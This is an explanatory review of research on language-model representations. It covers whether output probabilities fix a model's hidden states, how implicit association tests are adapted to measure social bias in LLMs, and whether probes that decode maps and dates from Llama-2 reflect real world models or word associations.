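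In the example with "dog" and "violin", suppose there is a third response, "tax", whose score is always 0. An outsider who sees exact probabilities can compute the logarithm of each response's probability relative to "tax". This gives (5, 0) for "dog", (2, −1) for "wolf" and (−1, 3) for "violin". These pairs are the hidden states multiplied by the response weights. Someone who knew the weights could solve for the hidden state of "dog" and get (3, 1), but without them, (3, 9) and (5, 0) fit the probabilities just as well.

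The elephant example is consistent with the theorem. A hidden layer in Braun and colleagues' networks can contain information that the next layer ignores, so they can rearrange that information without changing the network's output. The diversity condition rules this out for a language model's final hidden state, because any change to that state alters the relative probability of at least some tokens.

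### Probes, cosines and sampled words

A linear map can change the cosines while preserving everything that a linear probe reads. In the first network, a probe with the weights (1, 2) gives 3 + 2 = 5 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 2 for "violin". In the second network, a probe with the weights (1, 2/9) gives the same three numbers. In general, if A has changed the hidden states, multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of A⁻¹ restores its predictions. Researchers who train a new probe on each network will therefore find the same information in both. The first network's probe would fail on the second network, giving 21 for "dog" instead of 5.

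Cosines have no weights that can be adjusted to compensate for A. They stay the same if A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the vectors, but most matrices also stretch some directions more than others, which usually changes the cosines. As Nielsen and colleagues note, some measures of similarity, such as those based on canonical correlation analysis, are unaffected by any invertible linear map. The two networks in the example would be equivalent under such a measure. Representational similarity analysis with cosines tests for a more specific similarity, in the angles between vectors, and even a complete record of a model's probabilities doesn't determine those angles.

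Association norms are a far from complete record of a model's probabilities. With the scores 5, 0 and 0, the model answers "dog" with "fur" 98.7% of the time and with "string" or "tax" 0.7% of the time each. There is about an even chance that "string" never appears in 100 prompts. The exact probabilities show that "string" and "tax" are equally likely, but establishing this with any precision from samples would take many thousands of them. A forced-choice task that records only the model's top choices loses even more information, since scores of 5 and 50 lead to the same pick. The theorem also assumes that the models agree after every possible text, whereas an association study uses one or two prompts with different cues inserted.

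### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given text, it is the sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p*/*p*′), where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the two models assign to a token. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence, averaged over texts, can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the models' final hidden states. Their result requires only that there be at least M + 1 possible outputs.

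The construction starts with a model in which all token vectors have the same length and each hidden state is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely next token. The second model has the same vectors but assigns them to different tokens, and each token's group of hidden states moves with it. Each text therefore keeps its most likely next token, but its hidden state has new neighbours. As the token vectors get longer, the probability of that token approaches 1 in both models, so the divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero even though the hidden states stay where they are.

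Suppose that both models answer "beach" with "sand" 99.98% of the time. The first gives "sea" 0.019% and "tax" 0.001%, and the second reverses these two. The KL divergence is about 0.0005, too small to notice in a few hundred responses. But "sea" is 19 times as likely as "tax" in the first model, and "tax" is 19 times as likely as "sea" in the second, which suggests that the two models arrange the words very differently.

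Something like this also happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and found that some models that performed similarly well had quite dissimilar representations, apparently for the same reason as in the proof.

They also found a stricter measure of distance that does give a guarantee. It uses the variation in the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely outputs matter as well as likely ones. If two models that meet the diversity condition are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in each vector. Dissimilarity here means how far the representations are from being linear transformations of each other. The guarantee weakens as M grows, and for the 4,096-value hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 8,192ε. In experiments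 with artificial data, however, wider networks tended to be closer on this measure and to have more similar representations, so the representations of large models may be more similar than the limit suggests.

These results for language models all concern the final hidden state just before the model answers, whereas Schiekiera and colleagues used the hidden states of the cue. Two models with identical probabilities could still process "dog" quite differently in their middle layers, and researchers need interventions to find out which structure a model uses there.

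## Word association tests for hidden social bias

A person who says that women and men are equally suited to science may still associate physics more readily with men than with women. Psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to detect such links without asking about them. Researchers now give similar tests to language models, because a model that rejects openly stated stereotypes may still reproduce them when it pairs words.

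### From reaction times to word vectors

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person sorts words as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly a person associates flowers with pleasantness. The same procedure tests for racial bias when the names of White and Black Americans replace the flowers and insects.

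Psychologists disagree about what the test measures. Its scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and studies of whether the scores predict behaviour have had mixed results. Some psychologists think the test uncovers a prejudice that people hide or don't notice, while others think it picks up associations that anyone would learn from their surroundings, whether or not they agree with them. The second view could explain why African Americans also tend to favour European American names on the test, though less strongly than European Americans do, a finding mentioned in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016).

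Word vectors fit the second view well, since they consist entirely of associations learned from text. In the final version of that paper, published in 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, present the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word *w* is

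s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Here is an invented example with two flowers and two insects.

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| tulip | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
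| moth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| wasp | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The flowers average 0.2 and the insects −0.1, a difference of 0.3. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.18, so d is about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. This score measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how pleasant either set is or how far apart their averages are. Adding 0.3 to every value of s would move even the wasp to the pleasant side, and dividing every value by ten would make the differences tiny, but neither would change d.

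Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and found every human association they looked for. The table shows four of their ten tests.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size, people | Effect size, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
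| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Names of young and old people | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not comparable, because the human figures depend on how reaction times vary and the GloVe figures depend on how words vary. The 1.81 therefore doesn't mean that GloVe has a stronger gender bias than people do. The method also doesn't separate prejudice from fact. Using a variant of the test, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's vector is associated with female words and the share of its workers in the United States who are women.

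### Pairing words by prompt

WEAT needs a model's vectors, which companies rarely release. Its results are also a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer after alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and keep it from making offensive statements. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a test that needs only a prompt. The model receives two names or group labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and must write one of the two names or labels after each word.

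The score adds the share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype to the share of Ben's words that fit the male one, and subtracts 1. It is 0 when the pairing is unrelated to the stereotype and 1 when the pairing matches it completely. In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for a score of 1.

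Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four smaller models based on Llama. The 33,600 prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models' answers followed 19 of them, all except the negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names. Race produced the strongest effects, and the larger models tended to score higher. Yet GPT-4 had done well on earlier tests of open bias. In one test, when a question did not give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

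Bai and colleagues write that GPT-4 associates "black" with negativity more consistently than people do. The test format may partly explain this, because the model writes the whole list in one answer and each choice can depend on the ones before it. Once it has put "superb" with "white" and "horrible" with "black", it may continue to sort good words from bad, so a slight initial preference could produce a perfect score.

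### From associations to decisions

A second test turns each stereotype into a choice between two people. For example, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who are running workshops on weddings and management, and then recommends who should lead each workshop. The models refused about 20% of these prompts but none of the word lists. The reported test statistic implies that about 61% of the remaining decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group, where 50% would be unbiased. This tendency is clear but much weaker than GPT-4's sorting of "black" and "white" might suggest. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which adapts both tests to medicine, found a similar figure, 66.4%, and also less bias in decisions than in associations.

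Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks to see whether associations predict decisions. Each increase of 1 in the association score, the distance from no bias to complete bias, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the probability were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

However, GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that they could match each set of associations with a decision, as psychologists do for individual people. But a model that has just written "wedding – Julia" and "management – Ben" may recommend Julia for the wedding workshop because that is consistent with the text it just wrote. The correlation between associations and decisions could then arise even if nothing inside the model linked the two tasks before it wrote the list. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their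 decision task mirrors the association task, so the results may not fully apply to realistic decisions. GPT-4 showed less bias when they asked it about one person at a time, without a comparison.

They also compared the associations with word vectors. GPT-4's vectors are not public, so they calculated WEAT scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. This doesn't show that GPT-4's associations correspond to its hidden states, since any two systems trained on human text may pick up the same stereotypes. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, whose vectors are available, the two measures agreed when averaged but not from prompt to prompt.

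### What "implicit" means without reaction times

In people, "implicit" usually refers to a response that is hard to control, and the IAT demands speed to try to limit control. A language model has no comparable reaction time. It produces both a list of word pairs and a statement about equality one token at a time. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which adapts the IAT to 24 models, says its scores should be interpreted as "explicit semantic associations rather than unconscious implicit attitudes".

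Bai and colleagues largely agree. They use "implicit" for an indirect way of measuring associations and say that it implies nothing about whether a model or a person is conscious of them. In this sense, the word describes the question, which doesn't mention bias, rather than something hidden in the model. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) called the two tests "LLM Implicit Bias" and "LLM Decision Bias". The published version uses more accurate names, the "LLM Word Association Test" and the "LLM Relative Decision Test".

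One might still call a bias implicit if the model failed to recognise it in its own answers, but the evidence on whether models recognise it is mixed. GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its responses. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations after a follow-up prompt made it question its first answer. Reasoning before answering reduces the bias in some cases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

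### Races or colours

When an aligned model pairs "black" with "grenade", it might be using a racial stereotype that it avoids when asked about race directly, or it might be treating "black" as a colour and pairing a dark colour with a threatening object. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined models' internals in *Aligned but Blind* to find out which.

The first experiment compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, using 9,232 prompts. The indirect prompts asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each colour word once. The direct prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". Alignment cut agreement with the stereotypes on direct prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of stereotypical pairings on indirect prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.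 Part of this rise may come from better instruction-following, because a model that often answers at random scores closer to 50%.

Two variations of the prompt suggested that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. When Sun and colleagues told it to consider the words purely as colours, its score hardly changed, at 93.6%, but the score fell to 38.5% when they replaced the words with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake".

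To test this more directly, they used activation patching, copying hidden states from one prompt into another, on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the association prompts and inserted them in place of the masked word in the question "What does [MASK] refer to? Choose one: race or color". They recorded how much this changed the probability of each answer. Their "race blind score" is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", averaged over layers, so a positive score means that the hidden state looks more like a colour than a race.

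| Source of the hidden states | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Association prompt | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| Association prompt that specifies colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Association prompt with names | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Direct question about the stereotype | −0.051 | 0.005 |

Before alignment, the hidden states from the ordinary association prompt lean slightly towards race. After alignment, they look like colours, almost exactly as they do when the prompt specifies colours. Sun and colleagues also had the 70B models describe their own hidden states in words. For the association prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74% less often than the base model's.

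Sun and colleagues propose that an aligned model suppresses stereotypes only if it represents the words as racial. When the prompt is ambiguous, it represents them as colours, so nothing triggers the safeguards. If so, making the model represent race more strongly should reduce the bias. They tried two ways of doing this.

Replacing the hidden states for "black" and "white" in the association prompts with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotypical pairings in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race reduced the pairings to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked just as well (42.3%), while training only the last 12 reduced them to 58.7%.

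These experiments show that the hidden states for the two words affect the pairings, which no study of answers alone could establish. They support the rest of the explanation less strongly. Sun and colleagues did not locate the safeguards that a racial representation is supposed to trigger. Swapping in hidden states from another context might also move the model's answers towards 50% by disrupting its usual preference, and the paper describes no comparison with states from a sentence unrelated to race. Besides identifying the words as racial, many of the fine-tuning answers discussed disparities and bias, which could teach a model to avoid stereotypes directly.

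The contrast between polite answers and biased word pairings comes from the 70B model, but the patching and interventions used the 8B model. The 8B model was openly biased before any intervention, giving biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions. Fine-tuning its early layers reduced this figure to 11.5%, so it helped with open bias as well as biased pairings. It is less clear that the same mechanism explains the 70B model's behaviour.

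Even so, the 91.4% alone was not enough to reach the diagnosis, because a model could pair "black" with "grenade" every time whether it represents "black" as a race or as a colour. The first possibility suggests weakening the model's racial associations, while the second led Sun and colleagues to strengthen its representation of race. The variations with names and colours narrowed down the possibilities, but Sun and colleagues rightly call this evidence indirect. Names differ from colour words in other ways, and a model could detect that names are being used to test for racial bias without treating "black" as a colour elsewhere.

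Given this finding, some of what the earlier test by Bai and colleagues counted as racial bias may have been an association with a colour. The strongest racial effects they found involved the word "black", and the effects for African names were smaller. Sun and colleagues would still call this bias, because they count any pairing that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging how an answer affects readers, but it doesn't establish what the model represents.

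### Bias in association networks

Both prompt-based tests make the model choose between two groups. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) avoids this by using free associations. The method builds networks from norms such as the LLM World of Words and simulates priming in them, as in the test with "doctor" and "nurse". To look for a gender stereotype, a researcher could activate "woman" and "man" in turn and compare how much activation reaches "nurse".

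Because the human norms have the same format, the method can score people and models on the same scale, unlike WEAT and the test by Bai and colleagues. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella applied it to gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, and found similarities and differences between models and people. Researchers can also easily trace which intermediate words in the networks connect a group to a stereotype.

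They describe the networks as "proxies for the model's internal representations", partly on the grounds that people's free associations correlate with stable implicit attitudes. In models, however, Schiekiera and colleagues found that free associations match hidden states only weakly overall and somewhat better among a word's closest neighbours, so the networks may be more reliable for strong stereotypes than for weak ones. Nobody has yet shown this for social groups, so for now the scores are best treated as comparisons between what models and people say.

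### Bias or compliance with an odd instruction

In a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) argues that biased answers to word association prompts are unsurprising. Alignment changes a model's responses to certain kinds of prompts, and an unusual request, such as writing "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list, can fall outside them. Since there is no agreement on which prompts a fair test should sample, it is easy to find some that produce a large effect. She suggests giving more weight to tasks that people actually use models for, such as ranking job applications. This is a good argument against treating a test score as the amount of bias in a model. The associations can still be real, however, and a consistent direction across 19 stereotypes is hard to explain by the model's compliance with the prompt alone.

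Small changes to the prompt can also push the results in opposite directions. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) uses the test by Bai and colleagues to study the attitudes of GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and five other models towards Straattaal, a variety of Dutch shared by speakers from several ethnic groups. It includes prompts with and without the name of the variety, because earlier research had found more bias when the prompt names it. Sun and colleagues, however, found less bias when they made race more obvious. The Dutch study also instructs the models to answer as someone who does or does not identify as a Straattaal user, and so treats the point of view behind the associations as something a prompt can set.

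Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, use a version of the Implicit Association Test that has correct answers. For the word "salary", for example, the model might have to choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" in one round, and between "Female + Career" and "Male + Family" in the other. The option with "Career" is correct both times. To separate compliance from association, they first check whether the model gives a valid answer, and then whether it makes more mistakes when the pairings go against the stereotype.

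All three models gave valid answers more than 98% of the time, so refusals and formatting errors cannot explain the results. For gender and careers, accuracy was lower in rounds that went against the stereotype, by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points for GPT-5. Only the GPT-5 difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Each round had 80 words, so even Claude's difference was only about seven more mistakes per round. Cohen and Kincaid did not test other wordings of the prompt.

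They suggest that newer systems can substantially reduce this kind of interference. But a model that follows the rule perfectly will show no interference, even if it strongly associates men with careers. The test by Bai and colleagues has no correct answers, so that association could still determine which name the model writes after "salary".

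## Maps and timelines decoded from language models and from word vectors

Researchers use bias tests to measure a model's word associations, then draw conclusions about its hidden states from them. To decode maps, researchers probe the hidden states directly, and word associations are the rival explanation for what they find.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations that reflect the real world. They concluded that their evidence favours coherent representations.

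For "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates, including 39,585 places from around the world and 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. They ran each name through Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and recorded the hidden state at the name's last token in every layer. Then they fitted a probe on 80% of the names to predict location or date from the hidden state, and tested it on the rest.

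The probe was linear, and they fitted it by ridge regression. For latitude, this method chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (true latitude − predicted latitude)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The first sum is the total error over the places used for fitting, and the second penalises large weights. Each hidden state in the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 numbers, and with that many weights a probe could fit quirks of individual names. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which favours patterns that many names share. A separate set of weights predicts longitude.

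The usual score for such a probe, R², compares its errors with those from guessing the average every time. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total from guessing the average. Suppose the test places are Oslo, Madrid, Mumbai and Quito, at latitudes of about 60°, 40°, 20° and 0°. Guessing the average, 30°, gives errors of 30°, 10°, 10° and 30°, whose squares add up to 2,000. A probe that misses every city by 10° has squared errors totalling 400, so its R² is 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.8. A probe that gets three cities exactly right and misses the fourth by 20° also scores 0.8, although its typical prediction is much better. A probe that does worse than guessing the average has a negative R².

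| List | R², Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | R², Llama-2 with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did little better. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy.

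### Maps from newspapers

Word counts had produced rough maps long before this. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three American newspapers and computed the cosines between the names of 50 large US cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that similar items end up close together. This method doesn't use the true coordinates, as training a probe does. One axis of the arrangement correlated with longitude, at 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44. The method doesn't determine which end of an axis is north or east. The maps were much cruder than those made by 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a blank sheet. The cities' average positions on the students' maps correlated with the true longitudes and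 latitudes at 0.81 and 0.83.

Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could cause the analysis to group cities in the same state for a trivial reason. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with direct co-occurrences in a trillion-word collection and found similar correlations (0.36 and 0.32).

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that most such work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. A larger study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), compared Word2Vec with five language models of the time on 3,527 cities. It measured how much smaller a probe's average error was than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a small neural network as the probe, the reduction was 67% for Word2Vec, 59% for the best language model and 42% for GPT-2. With a linear probe,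 the large version of BERT had the greatest reduction, 56%, compared with 50% for Word2Vec. Errors averaged between 2,500 and 5,000 km, which is accurate enough to identify a continent but not much more. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the language models were too small, since the largest had 345 million weights.

### What the probe itself can learn

Researchers train a probe on correct answers, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from them rather than what the language model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on an older language model, ELMo, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. The model has no information about these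 random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word.

A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly in the real task and 71.2% in the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high score in the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could memorise almost anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this one, because the control task, unlike real language, makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, and so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

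Random labels are a less useful check for maps. A probe trained on randomly shuffled coordinates would fail on the test set because the names there are new to it, but a probe trained on the real coordinates can still memorise where countries are. Suppose the hidden state for every French place marks it as French, and likewise for every other country. The probe could then translate "French" into 46° north and 2° east and score well, even if the model does not represent where France is. It would score just as well if it were trained and tested on a map with whole countries moved, such as one with France in the middle of the Pacific.

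Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest Llama-2, this share averaged 7% normally and 16% for countries the probe had not seen. Random predictions would give 50%. The probe tended to place unseen countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map and concede that markers for larger regions could produce the same result. Leaving out whole centuries hardly affected the predictions for historical figures.

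The spelling of a place's name also gives clues to its location. A place whose name ends in "-shire" is probably in England, and a probe can learn this from the letters alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the R² for places in the world and the United States. But Llama-2's hidden states recover 63% to 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained, so they evidently contain much more about a place than its spelling. For instance, if spelling alone gave an R² of 0.5 and the hidden states gave 0.88, the hidden states would recover 0.38 of the missing 0.5, or 76%.

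In other studies, a baseline has done as well as the model's hidden states. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a decoder that tracks what is true at each point in short artificial stories. The decoder was right 98.1% of the time when given hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B, and 98.5% when given only the vectors that enter the model's first layer. It could keep track of events by itself, so its success doesn't show that the model tracks them.

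### The same names as word vectors

Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test with static embeddings, using the same places and historical figures and the same train-test split. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors. Predictions from these averages had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding.

Averaging has a drawback because it mixes up things that share a name. "Paris" has the same vector whether it is the capital of France or the town in Texas, and the vector for "Carl Sagan" blends every Carl with every Sagan. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns static vectors for words and a separate entity vector for each person or place with a Wikipedia article. The next table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

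| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 and 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 and 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
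| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is too small to distinguish from zero. For places, the entity vectors match Pythia on R², as Barenholtz emphasises, but their median error is twice as large. Pythia is usually close and occasionally very far off, like the probe that got three cities right and missed the fourth. Llama-2's advantage over the entity vectors also looks larger in kilometres than in R², since its median error is less than a third of theirs.

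The gain over averaged word vectors comes from processing inside the models. The vectors that enter Llama-2's first layer, averaged over all the tokens of a name, predict latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60, about the same as static embeddings.

To find what a probe might use in the word vectors, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words and correlated each one's similarity to the place names with the places' coordinates. Words with British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", are more similar to the names of eastern places. Words tied to American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", are more similar to the names of western places, and "dengue" and "madagascar" to those of southern places. The correlations reach 0.45.

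Barenholtz also removed the directions that particular groups of words span in the embedding. Removing the directions for country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, three times as much as removing those for comparable random words. Removing the directions for words such as "north" and "west" lowered R² no more than removing random ones did.

### Mostly countries and centuries

Barenholtz then examined Llama-2's extra accuracy by comparing it with oracles, which are predictors that are given part of the answer. The country oracle is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places, so it puts Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2 on the same places. A similar oracle for centuries scores 1.00, because a few decades make little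 difference on a timeline of nearly 2,800 years. A predictor can therefore get a very high R² on these lists without any information about where a place is within its country or when in a century someone died.

Llama-2's remaining errors are also largely about countries. Barenholtz replaced each of the model's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, which erases all differences within countries. This raised R² to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by century in the same way raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94.

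A real map should also place cities correctly within a country, with Lille north of Marseille. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35, and its longitudes at 0.23. GloVe's correlations are 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no representation's correlation exceeds about 0.14. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly in coarse sorting into countries and centuries, a task that suits word associations well.

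This describes the probe's predictions fairly but understates what the hidden states contain. Differences between countries make up about 96% of the variation in coordinates, so ordering places correctly within France would add little to the accuracy of a probe fitted to the whole world. Barenholtz also subtracted from the hidden states what a place's country predicts and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also subtracting what averaged word vectors predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's hidden states therefore contain moderately good information about where places are within their countries, and averaged word vectors account for only a small part of it. More specific associations, like those in the entity vectors, might account for more, but this test used only averaged word vectors.

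For historical figures, the same procedure left almost no correlation within centuries. The correlation was 0.13 after subtracting the century and 0.03 after also subtracting what the word vectors predict.

### Continents the probe has not seen

If the hidden states contained a map with latitude and longitude as fixed directions, a probe trained on four continents should work on a fifth. Barenholtz left out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn. For every representation, the probe's predictions were worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the test places were on continents included in the probe's training data. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the probe for Llama-2 was trained without the Americas, its median longitude error was 152°, nearly halfway around the world.

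This rules out a simple map, but not every kind of map. A probe that has seen hardly any longitudes between −30° and −170° has to extrapolate very far. Longitude also jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific, although places on either side are neighbours. Llama-2 might arrange places correctly on a curved surface that a linear probe can convert into degrees only where it has seen examples. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with countries led them to a similar view, that the relative positions come from the model while the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

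jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided the jump in longitude by predicting three coordinates for each place on a globe. With Llama-3-8B, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. However, this test left out some 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not say which country they were in. The remaining places were therefore ones that the model could already sort by country, which is most of what a high score requires.

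Predictions of dates generalize a little better. When Barenholtz left out one of five periods at a time, the R² for year of death was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and negative for all the static vectors. The earliest and latest periods were the hardest because the probe had to extrapolate. For figures who died between 1600 and 1814, a period with training data before and after it, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe, close to their usual errors of 101 and 174. Word vectors can also place people from a period left out of training roughly between their predecessors and successors.

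### Limits of the baseline

The entity vectors had an advantage because someone had already matched each one to the right place, whereas Llama-2 received only a name such as "Paris" and had to infer which Paris it was. The vectors and the list of places also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz therefore presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor to the language models. Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and these are easier to decode from every representation. For the places without an entity vector, Llama-2's R² is only about 0.7.

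Averaged word vectors have the opposite problem. They ignore word order and context, so they probably understate what associations can provide.

The largest language model in the comparison has 7 billion weights, and many claims about world models concern much larger ones. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used the same list of places in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* and found that accuracy rises steadily with size in many families of models. Even tiny models gave recognisable maps. Errors were somewhat smaller in countries whose names occur more often in the training text, while the population of a place made no difference. The link with frequency fits an explanation in terms of associations, but any system that learns geography from text would do better on countries that the text mentions more often.

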